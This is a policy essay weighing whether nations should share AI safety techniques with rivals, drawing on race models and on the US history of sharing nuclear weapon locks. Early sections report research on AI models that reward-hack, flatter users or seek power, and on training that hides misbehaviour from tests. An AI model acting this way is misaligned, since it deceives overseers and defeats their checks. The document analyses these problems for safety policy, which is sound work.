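Recipients should also expect results to vary by problem. The best methods that Chen and colleagues report closed 96 per cent of the gap for reward hacking, where a model exploits a flaw in how people measure success instead of doing the task. They closed 41 per cent for power-seeking and 26 per cent for sycophancy. In the formula for the value of sharing, these differences affect *f*, the fraction of the danger that a technique removes, although the share of a benchmark gap that a technique closes is at best a rough estimate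 of *f*.

Another experiment suggests that withholding a method may not delay rivals for long. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had received some initial training in good behaviour but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65 per cent of the safety gap on automated audits, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. Its best solution used only about 2,400 training examples.

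A rival with a strong research agent and a good set of audits might therefore come close to the leader's results within days. That would weaken the arguments both for and against sharing, because the leader would lose little and the rival would gain little. But both models came from the same company, and the audits covered only the ten failures that Sonnet 5 worked on. Matching those ten scores is much easier than matching everything Anthropic's training does.

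### Where present methods fall short

Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is mostly compatible with the results that Kutasov and colleagues published seven months earlier, which showed that some kinds of training carry over to new situations better than others. They did not show that any of it carries over reliably, and they said they could not rule out situations in which Claude would cause harm on its own.

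This is a serious problem for a recipient. If a technique can fail when the same laboratory's model moves from chatting to running software, the recipient cannot assume it will work in a different laboratory, on a different base model and for a different purpose without testing it again. Chen and colleagues did not check whether their improvements would last if a developer then trained the model extensively on other tasks, as a rival almost certainly would to make the model useful.

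A poor transfer could also be hard to notice. When Kutasov and colleagues trained models on scenarios similar to their tests, the test scores improved but the models did no better on separate audits. They consider such training risky because it makes bad behaviour harder to detect but removes little of it. A rival that received a training recipe and the test it was built for could get similarly misleading scores and trust a dangerous model. It would be safer to share the recipe and judge the result with tests that the people doing the training had never seen.

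Automated research may make this worse. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that AI agents doing alignment research could lead people to believe that a badly misaligned system is safe, even if the agents aren't sabotaging the work. Chen and colleagues avoided much of this danger by choosing failures that benchmarks can measure. There are no benchmarks for failures that nobody has discovered, so neither the agents nor a rival government would have anything to check the work against.

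In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but said he remained very worried about future ones. If he is right, the techniques a country can share today would mainly improve systems that are not yet the most dangerous. The country would have to keep sharing as models changed, and a rival could not save this year's techniques for a system far more capable than any it has now.

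A technique that controlled such a system might have a much larger capability spillover than any measured so far, because the system's owner could stop restricting it.

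## Whether shared safety techniques make a race safer

Sharing a safety technique with a rival could make an AI race more dangerous even if the technique works perfectly on the rival's systems and gives the rival no new capability. Both countries might race harder if safety became easier to achieve. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem with mathematical models. Most of the numbers in these models are invented, so they can't predict what the United States and China would do, but they help to show which assumptions favour sharing and which don't.

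### A race that only one team can win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner's system affects the outcome. It works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

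A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its system works. Everyone gets 0 if there is a disaster. If another team wins and its system works, the losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses a safety of *s*, the runner-up can win only by choosing a safety below *s* − Δ. Its system would then work with a probability of just under *s* − Δ, which is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). So the runner-up accepts second place as long as

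*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), or *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without letting a less careful runner-up overtake it, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is greater than 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.8, its safety is only 0.375, and the race ends in disaster more than half the time.

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability, and teams that don't know even that. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas, if each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2.

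| | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Reducing enmity between teams never makes the race more dangerous. Adding teams usually does, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Then only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

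Armstrong and colleagues find that a race can become more dangerous when teams know more about each other's capabilities and their own. A team has a reason to gamble if it learns that it is weak, or to hurry if it is leading and learns that a rival is close. This is a drawback of sharing scores from dangerous-capability tests, even if that seems safer than sharing the tests themselves, because two countries could learn from the scores that they are nearly level. But a country could also learn that it is too far behind to bother racing, and the same study finds that when both enmity and differences in capability are small, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own.

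### Giving the runner-up the same technique

*Racing to the Precipice* does not include a safety technique that one team could give to another, so the example below adds one, with numbers chosen purely for illustration. The technique reduces the amount that safety takes off a team's score to a fraction *k* of what it was, so a team using it scores *c* − *ks*. The lead stays at 0.3 and enmity at 0.8, and *k* is 0.5.

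If only the leader has the technique, the runner-up must choose a safety level below 0.5*s* − 0.3 to win. It accepts second place as long as 0.5*s* − 0.3 ≤ 0.2*s*. This is true for any *s* up to 1, so the leader can be completely safe.

If both have the technique and the leader's safety is *s*, the runner-up can win with any safety below *s* − Δ/*k*, which is *s* − 0.6. It accepts second place as long as *s* − 0.6 ≤ 0.2*s*, so *s* can be at most 0.75.

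Sharing lowers the leader's safety because it lets the runner-up overtake at less risk to itself. Without the technique, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to 0.2 to beat a completely safe leader, and its expected payoff is 0.2 anyway if it lets the leader win. With the technique, it can win with a safety of 0.4, so it would rather race. The leader then has to reduce its own safety until the runner-up no longer gains by overtaking. The leader is still twice as safe as it was before anyone had the technique.

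All this assumes that the runner-up's system does no harm once the race is over. Suppose instead that the runner-up also finishes and deploys its system, and that a failure of either system would be a disaster for both countries. Assume the runner-up's safety is 0.4 without the technique and 0.8 with it, and the two systems fail independently.

| Who has the technique | Leader's safety | Runner-up's safety | Chance that neither fails |
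|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.375 | 0.4 | 0.15 |
| Leader only | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.60 |

Withholding the technique is better if only the winner's system matters (1.0 against 0.75), but sharing is better if both systems do (0.60 against 0.40). If the runner-up might not deploy its system, sharing is better when the chance that it will is more than about 56 per cent.

The safety of the runner-up's AI will matter unless one country gains the power to shut down the other's AI projects. People who think the first country with superintelligence could stop everyone else from building it have reason to consider only the safety of the winner's AI. So far, no country has stopped its rivals in this way. Chinese companies keep releasing models some months after American companies release comparable ones, and both sets of models are in use at the same time.

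The example is also sensitive to its other numbers:

- **The lead.** If the technique brings some capability with it and the lead shrinks from 0.3 to 0.2, the leader's safety falls to 0.5. The chance that neither system fails is then 0.40, the same as if the leader had kept the technique to itself.
- **The strength of the technique.** If *k* is 0.375 or less, the leader can be completely safe even when both countries have the technique.
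- **Enmity.** Armstrong and colleagues suggest that countries could build trust by sharing technologies or discoveries. If sharing lowered enmity from 0.8 to 0.6, the leader could again be completely safe.

When the teams are the worst of enemies, sharing does not reduce the leader's safety. At an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.6 whether or not the runner-up has the technique. A runner-up that hates the leader this much would race with no precautions if it had to, and a technique that makes precautions less burdensome does not help a team that takes none. In this model, the worry about sharing applies mainly to rivals who dislike losing but would still prefer it to a disaster.

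### When cheaper safety leads to more risk

Risk compensation means taking more risk because a protective measure has made each risk smaller. The post *Notes on risk compensation* cites a 1975 study by the economist Sam Peltzman, who found that drivers largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. The evidence is apparently especially strong for NASCAR, the American car-racing series. The post also suggests that RLHF, by making AI models more reliable, may have made some laboratories comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would have.

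Risk compensation doesn't require a rival. In the post's model, outsiders do an amount *S* of safety work, and a laboratory then decides how capable a system to deploy. A simple formula for the chance of avoiding catastrophe is exp(−*C*/*S*), which falls as capability *C* rises, but more slowly if there has been more safety work. A catastrophe is worth 0 to the laboratory, life without AI is worth *b*, and life with AI is worth *b* + *C*. The laboratory does best by choosing *C* = *S* − *b*, or no AI at all if *S* is less than *b*. The table shows what happens when *b* is 1.

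| Safety work | Capability chosen | Chance of survival | Chance of survival if capability cannot exceed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 47% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 74% |
| 30 | 29 | 38% | 90% |

The first improvements in safety make a catastrophe more likely, because they make it worthwhile for a laboratory to try a project it would otherwise have abandoned. Further improvements eventually make a catastrophe less likely if there is a limit to how much capability is useful. Otherwise, the laboratory keeps using the added safety to build more powerful systems.

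Aviation followed the second pattern, according to *Notes on risk compensation*. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes. Once flying was common, further safety work made each flight much safer, because airlines had little to gain from flying recklessly. A NASCAR driver, by contrast, can often improve the odds of winning by going a little faster. An AI race may be closer to NASCAR, though the post leaves open how large the effect is for AI.

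The effect of sharing also depends on timing. If a laboratory has already decided what to deploy, safety work from outside makes the system safer without leading the laboratory to take more risks. So a country worried about risk compensation might prefer to share a technique late, when its rival can no longer change its plans. But that would also leave the rival's engineers little time to adapt the technique to their own system.

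Competition usually makes risk compensation worse. Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe built a model of this effect. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* introduces the model with a puzzle in which researchers find a cheap way to make many AI systems safe and tell every relevant company and government, but several years later the systems in use are as risky as before.

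Whether sharing safety techniques makes a race safer depends on how companies trade safety against performance. A safety breakthrough lets a company build a safer system than it could before at any given level of performance. But the company can also build a more powerful system without taking more risk than before, and if it doesn't, a competitor might. In some cases competition cancels the whole improvement in safety.

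Companies can't do this if they are at what Modeling Cooperation calls the performance boundary, where any further gain in performance would be too expensive, so the added safety makes their systems safer. Reckless companies are likely to be at this boundary already, because they never held back for safety. Careful companies have more room to speed up, and only large safety improvements are certain to make their systems safer. This adds to the case for sharing with a reckless rival rather than a careful one.

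In this model, a shared technique leaves the world worse off than if nobody had discovered it only if the improvement works at every level of performance and a particular mathematical rule decides who wins. Modeling Cooperation considers this combination highly unlikely in practice. The model leaves out one way companies could compensate. Safety research might lead to new technology and push the performance boundary outward.

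### Rivals who can choose to wait

A safety technique can more easily backfire if it persuades a country to use a technology it was leaving alone. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper, models two states competing to be the first to use a powerful technology. In each period, a state can use the most capable version it knows how to build, use a weaker but safer version, or wait. Both states may learn more over time, and one that learns enough can use the technology without danger. If there is a disaster, both states lose 1. Otherwise, the winner loses nothing and the loser loses *e*.

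In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state starts ahead. If the most capable version carries a risk of disaster below about 17 per cent, both states use it immediately. Between about 17 and 20 per cent, the trailing state holds back. Above about 20 per cent, both wait, and if the trailing state catches up, they use only the weaker version.

Now suppose both states receive a technique that cuts the risk of each attempt from 22 to 16 per cent. The table gives the chance that the race eventually ends in disaster, calculated from the model's rules for this example and for a second one in which enmity is 0.6.

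| Enmity | Without the technique | With the technique |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4% | 17% |
| 0.6 | 24% | 17% |

The technique makes a disaster about four times as likely when enmity is low, because two states that would have waited now rush ahead. If enmity is high, they would have rushed ahead anyway, so the technique makes them safer. Stafford and colleagues also conclude, more generally, that the less hostile the rivals are, the more effective a safety improvement has to be before it lowers the total risk.

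This is a problem for selective sharing, because governments find it easiest to share with rivals they are on tolerable terms with, and a modest safety improvement is most likely to backfire with those rivals. But it can backfire only if the rival is holding back, which armies are more likely to do than companies.

Stafford and colleagues also find that a close race is sometimes safer than one with a clear leader. A laggard that hates losing and has a decent chance of winning with inferior technology may gamble on it. If it catches up, it may become more cautious because it can get the same performance with less risk. When enmity is lower, or the laggard's technology is too poor to win, the laggard waits, and a close race is more dangerous. The familiar argument that a long lead gives the leader time to be cautious therefore depends on how the laggard responds.

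Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers may sometimes do better to delay sharing a safety improvement until it is large enough to reduce the danger substantially. Their example is autonomous weapons, where a partial improvement might end armies' hesitation to use them while serious risks remain. Researchers could also work on the safety of a less powerful version, which might draw states away from the dangerous one.

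These results describe the safest outcome that the two states could settle into. In some cases the model also allows a more dangerous outcome, in which each state rushes because it expects the other to. The model's conclusions about when to share therefore depend on the assumption that the states will reach the safest outcome.

### Which kinds of openness help

The categories in Bostrom's 2017 paper on openness correspond well to the quantities in the race model he co-wrote. Openness about science and code reduces the lead, Δ. If everyone has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate the teams, so more of them are near the front. A larger group also finds it harder to agree to slow down.

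Openness about goals can reduce enmity between rivals, and Bostrom suggests that owning shares in each other's companies or running joint research ventures could do the same. Openness about capabilities helps society prepare but can also intensify the race.

Openness about safety techniques mainly reduces the safety cost, *k*. Bostrom thought this kind of openness was clearly good as long as it did not lead to too much openness of other kinds. That condition isn't quite enough, because in the worked example above the leader became less safe after sharing a technique that revealed nothing else. His conclusion still holds for that example if the runner-up is likely to deploy its system, but not if only the winner's system counts.

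General openness about AI may help safety research less than capability research. Bostrom argues that safety researchers would probably publish most of their work anyway, so a push for more openness would mostly release other kinds of knowledge. If so, a country that wants to make a race safer would do better to share its safety techniques than to open up all its AI research.

He also thinks that openness about science and code does less harm early in a race, because anything a laboratory publishes long before the decisive stage would probably have spread by then. The same reasoning applies to safety techniques that also improve capabilities somewhat. If a technique is useful now and rivals will soon discover it themselves, the giver loses little by sharing it. The giver loses more by sharing a technique that appears just before the end of the race, which is also when a rival might need it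 most.

Safety techniques that barely slow a system down are especially valuable in a close race, where the leader could be overtaken if it used a safe but slow system. A leader with more time could use one until researchers find a better method or countries agree to prevent the launch of faster but less safe systems.

Joint safety research might also bring in outside volunteers, who Bostrom suggests may care more about the public good than a project's own staff do. If a project is unusually careful, though, outsiders might be less conscientious than its staff and dilute its focus. Two rival governments would presumably each consider their own project the careful one.

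### Races in which each side can respond

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their level of safety once and cannot react to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can speed up or slow down at any moment. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

In the model, safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. There is no danger while both firms stay within what safety research can handle. If either goes beyond that point, both risk a disaster that would end their profits, even if the firm that went too far then pauses. A firm's profit rises at a rate α with its own capability and falls at a smaller rate β with its rival's.

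The firms can race at top speed or pace themselves so that they advance only as fast as safety research. In the simplest version of the model, going beyond the safe level always brings the same rate of disaster, λ (the Greek letter lambda). Two cutoffs then determine what happens:

- If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), firms that start level at the limit of safety cannot sustain pacing, and racing is stable.
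- If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is stable and all-out racing is not.
- If λ is between the two, both are stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other.

The table shows how faster safety research changes the outcome when λ is 0.3, α is 2 and β is 1.

| Speed of safety research | Lower cutoff | Upper cutoff | What is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Racing |
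| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Pacing |

Faster safety research makes pacing more attractive because the firms give up less speed by staying safe. So if pooling their research let two countries control more capable systems sooner, they would have less reason to race.

A technique that only makes it less dangerous to go beyond the safe level has the opposite effect. Suppose safety research advances at 0.8 and a better emergency shutdown halves λ to 0.15. That is below the lower cutoff of 0.2, so two firms that might have stayed at the safe level, with no risk, will race instead. This is risk compensation again, but only this kind of safety technique causes it. A government deciding what to share could therefore ask whether a technique lets people control more capable systems or merely limits the damage from systems they can't control.

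Even very fast safety research might not end the race. Fudenberg and Koh show that if the danger grows steadily as capability moves further beyond the safe level, racing can remain stable no matter how close the speed of safety research comes to the firms' top speed. Two rivals who each expect the other to race may both race, even though both would prefer that neither did.

Hidden capabilities also make restraint harder. If a firm can develop a model for months before its rival finds out, it can build a lasting lead by cheating. In the middle range of danger, pacing works only if firms detect cheating quickly enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could speed up detection by having outside evaluators track their internal progress.

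Openness about capabilities helps here but did harm in *Racing to the Precipice* because the teams in that paper moved only once, so learning about a close rival could only make them hurry. When each side can respond to the other, the same information lets it punish cheating, which gives both a reason not to cheat. But if a few months of secret work could decide the race, finding out afterwards would not help much, because it would be too late to respond.

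*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) divides the pressure to race into impatience, the harm a developer's risks do to others, and the contest with rivals. A shared safety technique could reduce the harm to others without making the prize for winning less tempting. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* covers a working paper by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn. According to Gan, the working paper finds that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending toward speed. Similarly, more teams usually meant more danger in *Racing to the Precipice*.

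*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest alone could lead countries toward a moratorium on superintelligence. If so, a technique that made superintelligence look somewhat safer could weaken their reason to stop racing.

### What the models leave out

Few of these models include a decision to share a safety technique. Stafford and Trager's model of technology-sharing bargains lets a leader share its discoveries but leaves out investment in safety. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race between the United States and China, and assumes that both players learn about safety at the same rate, whatever they do. Fudenberg and Koh likewise assume that both firms benefit from the same safety research. Models that make this kind of assumption can show what happens when everyone becomes safer, but not when one country keeps its methods to itself.

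The models also rest on extreme assumptions about who suffers from an accident. Every disaster in *Racing to the Precipice* is equally bad for all the teams. In the *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) game, the risk falls only on the company that takes it. An unsafe company moves 1.5 steps per round instead of 1, but it may lose everything it has earned while its rival loses nothing. Real accidents would probably be somewhere in between.

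Another simplification is that each developer weighs safety against performance consistently. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* points out that how much a safety measure reduces a system's usefulness may explain less than half of the measure's political feasibility. A government might reject a technique that barely reduces usefulness because it came from a rival, or adopt one that reduces it a lot because voters were frightened. The companies building the systems and the officials negotiating with the rival may also want different things.

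In most of the models, developers know how safe their systems are, but real developers don't. *Notes on risk compensation* finds that misjudging the danger can strengthen risk compensation, weaken it or make no difference, depending on how the error changes as safety work accumulates. For example, a laboratory that always thinks it has twice as much protection as it really has takes too much risk, but further safety work still moves its actual risk in the same direction as it would if the laboratory judged correctly.

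The models in Armstrong et al. and Stafford et al. also exclude states that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory, which would mean an enmity above 1. Such a state would be very dangerous, and it might use a safety technique only if doing so helped it win.

The largest gap in the evidence is how governments respond when a dangerous technology becomes safer. The behavior of drivers and airlines is a poor guide to how states act in an arms race. Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison, because governments had to weigh the benefit of preventing accidents against the fear that safer weapons would encourage riskier postures.

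## What the United States did with nuclear weapon locks

Nuclear weapons raised a similar question decades earlier about sharing safety techniques with rivals. A rebellious Soviet officer who fired a missile without orders might have killed Americans, so the United States had a reason to help the Soviet Union lock its weapons. Matheny cites the lock, called a permissive action link (PAL), as a precedent for AI.

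In *Keep your enemies safer*, the political scientist Ding (2024) compares four cases in which the United States had to decide how much to share: the Soviet Union (1961–1963), China (1990–1999), Pakistan (1998–2003), and Russia (1994–2007). The United States helped the Soviet Union and Russia but kept its locks from China and Pakistan. Ding argues that a simple technique can spread as an idea, while a complex one depends on tacit knowledge, and therefore on trust between experts, which takes years to build.

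### From a combination lock to a part of the warhead

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded switch in the circuit that fires a nuclear weapon. *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004) lists whom it is meant to stop: enemy countries, terrorists, American troops who have gone rogue or are under pressure, and America's own allies. Allies were the original reason for the locks, because the United States kept nuclear weapons in West Germany, Turkey and other NATO countries, and Congress worried that a host country's army might take control of them. In June 1962, President Kennedy decided to buy locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those assigned to allied forces (White House, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO*, 1962).

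Some of the first locks were mechanical combination locks, and the electromechanical switches that followed took a four-digit code. Four digits allow 10,000 codes, so a thief who tried one every five seconds would get through them all in about 14 hours. A thief who understood the weapon might also open it and wire around the switch.

Later locks make both kinds of attack much harder. The newest American type has a 12-digit code and disables the weapon after several wrong entries. With five guesses, a thief would have a one in 200 billion chance of success. *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* (Sanger and Broad, 2007) reports that some locks respond to wrong codes with a small explosion that ruins the warhead. Bellovin quotes a designer who said that bypassing the lock should be like taking out a patient's tonsils "from the wrong end". Designers therefore bury it deep inside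 the weapon.

An environmental sensing device also protects a warhead by keeping it from arming until sensors have registered the conditions of a real attack in the right order. On a long-range missile, these are strong acceleration at launch, a period of free fall, and strong deceleration as the warhead re-enters the atmosphere. A warhead in a stolen lorry does not go through that sequence, so it would not arm even if the thieves had the code.

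An American could explain the 1962 lock in a sentence, and a competent foreign engineer could work out the rest. For a modern lock, the engineer would need to know which parts of the warhead to disable, where to hide the switch and how to keep it working in a fire. These details are hard to discuss without discussing how the warhead works.

### The Soviet Union learns of the idea

American officials began telling the Soviet Union about the locks almost as soon as they had them. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Defense Department's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the locks in a speech at an arms control symposium in Ann Arbor, Michigan. American scientists also discussed them with Soviet colleagues in Chicago and at the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both blocs met unofficially to talk about nuclear dangers.

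The motive was self-protection, because if a Soviet officer launched a missile without orders, American commanders would have only minutes to decide whether Moscow was attacking. The main risk was that talking about locks could reveal how America controlled its own weapons. But the speech and the conversations conveyed little more than the purpose of the locks and the general principle, and the United States did not hand over any devices, codes or circuit designs.

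The Soviet Union later fitted electronic locks. When it broke up in 1991, Ukraine was left with the world's third-largest nuclear stockpile but could not use it, partly because Moscow controlled the locks. This is good evidence that the Soviets adopted the technique, but weaker evidence that they got it from McNaughton. Soviet leaders had their own reasons to stop generals from launching missiles, and they could easily have thought of a coded switch themselves. The United States also reportedly offered them its technology again in 1971.

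### Russia gets more than an idea

By the 1990s, American and Russian weapon scientists could work together on much harder problems because many of them had already met. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country let the other's scientists bring instruments to its test site and measure the power of a nuclear explosion. This was a trial of ways to check that both countries kept to a limit on underground tests, and it also gave people who had spent their careers designing weapons against each other a practical job to do together.

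After the Soviet collapse, Americans worried more about Russia's weakness than its strength. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes a Russian nuclear complex short of money and losing scientists to other jobs. Hecker directed Los Alamos, one of the main American weapons laboratories, from 1986 to 1997. Under the Nunn-Lugar programme, the United States paid to help Russia and other former Soviet states keep their nuclear weapons, materials and experts secure. American laboratories also began working directly with Russian weapons institutes.

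In December 1994, the United States and Russia agreed to exchange technical information on protecting warheads from accidents and theft. This became the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange, which continued until 2007. Sanger and Broad report that both countries declassified information about their warheads to make such help easier.

The United States had reasons to be careful, since Russia could still destroy it. But the Soviet Union had carried out 715 nuclear tests, and its successors had little to learn about making a bomb explode. Hecker describes the Americans and Russians as working together as peers. Still, officials told Sanger and Broad that the United States had given other countries ideas about the safeguards in its weapons, but not the technologies themselves.

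### China asks and the United States refuses

China wanted help with locks earlier than Ding's dates suggest. According to Hecker, Chinese weapon scientists let Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, visit their nuclear test site at Lop Nur in 1982, and he returned with a Chinese request for PAL technology. The Department of Energy refused, saying that the nuclear non-proliferation treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted.

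The Clinton administration considered the matter again in the early 1990s and also refused. Sanger and Broad report that its experts feared the technology would improve Chinese warheads and show China how American ones worked.

China apparently needed help making its warheads safer. In a 1994 paper for the Department of Energy, Hecker and his colleagues concluded that China had designed its warheads mainly for reliability and depended on careful handling to keep them safe. A warhead is "one-point safe" if there is no significant nuclear blast when the explosive around its nuclear core goes off by accident at a single point. China's warheads did not seem to meet this standard or to use the newer explosives that are much harder to set off by accident.

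By then, the two countries' weapon scientists had been visiting each other for years. In 1990, China showed five Americans around Lop Nur and other weapons sites, although it knew that only two were weapon scientists and the others had links to intelligence work. In October 1994, Hecker took four colleagues to China's main weapons laboratory, in Mianyang. He returned and recommended cooperation on four subjects, including nuclear weapon safety. He learned only later that China had tested a weapon during his visit, as a step towards more advanced warheads.

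Washington approved a much narrower programme. The State Department limited it to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and safeguarding nuclear material, and officials from six agencies oversaw the scientists' contacts. Hecker writes that most of Washington was worried about Chinese espionage and possible Chinese help to Pakistan and North Korea. Joint projects began in 1997. The most important was a week-long demonstration in Beijing in June 1998 of technology for guarding and tracking nuclear material. Hecker hoped that success with such projects would eventually let the scientists return to weapon safety.

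The American and Chinese laboratories never got that far. In 1995, a Chinese informant gave the CIA evidence that China had detailed information about the W-88, an advanced American warhead. A congressional committee led by Christopher Cox concluded in 1999 that China had stolen American warhead designs, and newspapers reported that the leak came from Los Alamos. A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained secrets through espionage and that these had probably sped up its weapons work. But the panel thought China had more likely used the secrets to inform its own designs than to copy American ones, and it advised the government not to end scientific contacts, which could improve safety. Congress and government agencies discouraged contact anyway, and China ended contact with the American laboratories.

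An attempt to revive the exchanges in 2004 failed over the wording of a letter. A Chinese general wanted it to say that past cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial", but after the Cox report, Bush administration officials would agree only to "legal". Civilian cooperation recovered better. American laboratories helped China protect radioactive material near the venues of the 2008 Olympics, and the two countries opened a nuclear security training centre near Beijing in 2016. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a Stanford University programme that continued technical work with Chinese experts from 2014 to 2020. According to the nonprofit NTI (2026), competition between the two countries had derailed official work on nuclear security by July 2026. NTI was still bringing their experts together unofficially.

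Hecker helped create the exchanges and has an obvious interest in defending them, but his account also contains some of the best evidence for worrying about them. He thinks China wanted to learn how American laboratories worked more than it wanted particular secrets. Scientists who returned from the United States brought back more rigorous experiments and better ways of checking computer models. China then rebuilt its weapons laboratories on the American model and opened a graduate school inside them to preserve tacit knowledge. Most of these lessons came through universities and open research rather than through the exchanges on safeguards. Still, scientists who work together closely enough to pass on a difficult safety technique can also pass on much other knowledge.

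Chinese weapons changed even though the United States refused to help. China claimed to have demonstrated the safer kind of explosive in a July 1996 test, and Hecker and his colleagues suspected that Russia might have helped China with locks by 1994. The United States also lost one of its few sources of information about the Chinese weapons programme.

### Pakistan gets fences and helicopters

The United States debated giving Pakistan nuclear security techniques after Pakistan's 1998 weapons tests and again after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Sanger and Broad report that many government nuclear experts wanted to offer permissive action links (PALs) the second time because they considered Pakistan's arsenal one of the world's most vulnerable to terrorists. American forces were about to enter Afghanistan, and some officials feared that the Taliban would go looking for Pakistani weapons.

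Lawyers at the State Department and elsewhere ruled that sharing the locks with Pakistan would break both the non-proliferation treaty and American law. Other officials feared that Pakistan would learn too much about American weapons from them. In 1998, when the Clinton administration still hoped to persuade Pakistan to give up its bombs, another objection was that helping to lock them would suggest America had accepted them.

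The United States instead spent almost $100 million over about six years on helicopters, night-vision goggles, detection equipment, fences, surveillance systems and training. None of this required discussing the inside of a warhead. The spending was about 1 per cent of American aid to Pakistan in that period, according to *Managing the Danger from Pakistan's Nuclear Stockpile*.

Pakistani officials were also suspicious, fearing that an American lock might contain a hidden "kill switch" that would let the United States turn off their weapons. The fear was plausible, because some American PALs are designed to accept a code that disables the weapon completely. Pakistan could have avoided this risk by building its own locks from American designs, but American officials were least willing to share those designs.

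Distrust also limited the help that Pakistan did accept. Pakistan often would not show Americans where or how it used the equipment, because that could reveal where its weapons were. A former official told Sanger and Broad that "you are never sure what you really accomplished".

In 2003, rumours appeared that the United States had supplied Pakistan with PALs after all. Pakistan denied this and said it had developed its own, according to the Center for American Progress, an American policy institute. Even if it did, outsiders do not know how good they are.

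### Could locks have encouraged riskier deployments?

An army without locks can protect its nuclear weapons by keeping them disassembled or by storing the warheads away from the missiles. China long kept its warheads separate, and analysts believed that Pakistan did something similar. Weapons stored this way are hard to use quickly, with or without permission. One argument against giving these countries PALs was that their armies might then feel safe enough to assemble the weapons, move them closer to the front and keep them ready to fire.

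America's experience gives this argument some support. Locks let the United States spread its nuclear weapons more widely in Europe without giving up control of them. Wider deployment could cancel the safety gained on each weapon. A lock that removes four-fifths of the risk from each assembled weapon still leaves the total risk higher if the army assembles more than five times as many.

The military also has to use the lock properly. American commanders resisted PALs for years because they feared losing their independence or finding their weapons locked in a crisis. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear safety, said that the air force kept the codes for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977. The air force later told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code to enable a missile, which does not quite contradict Blair's claim about how the codes were set.

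But the countries that did not get American locks offer little evidence that withholding them encouraged restraint. China has expanded its arsenal to perhaps 600 warheads, and Hecker describes its missile force as increasingly ready for use. A government that wants its weapons on alert may put them there with whatever locks it has. Nobody has shown that the army in either China or Pakistan held back because it lacked a good lock.

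### How well does trust explain the four decisions?

The four cases fit Ding's thesis neatly.

| Recipient | Technique | Ties between experts | Shared | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–1963 | Simple coded switch | Few | The idea | Devices and designs |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | Advanced warhead safety and security | Strong | Declassified information and technical advice | The locks themselves |
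| China, 1990–1999 | Advanced locks | Growing, then broken off | Ways to guard and track nuclear material | Help with locks |
| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Advanced locks | Weak | Equipment and training | Help with locks |

The lack of trust between the United States and the Soviet Union mattered little because the Soviets needed only an idea. Russia needed far more help, which the United States could provide through relationships that the Joint Verification Experiment and the laboratory exchanges had already created. China and Pakistan needed almost as much help but had no comparable relationships with the United States.

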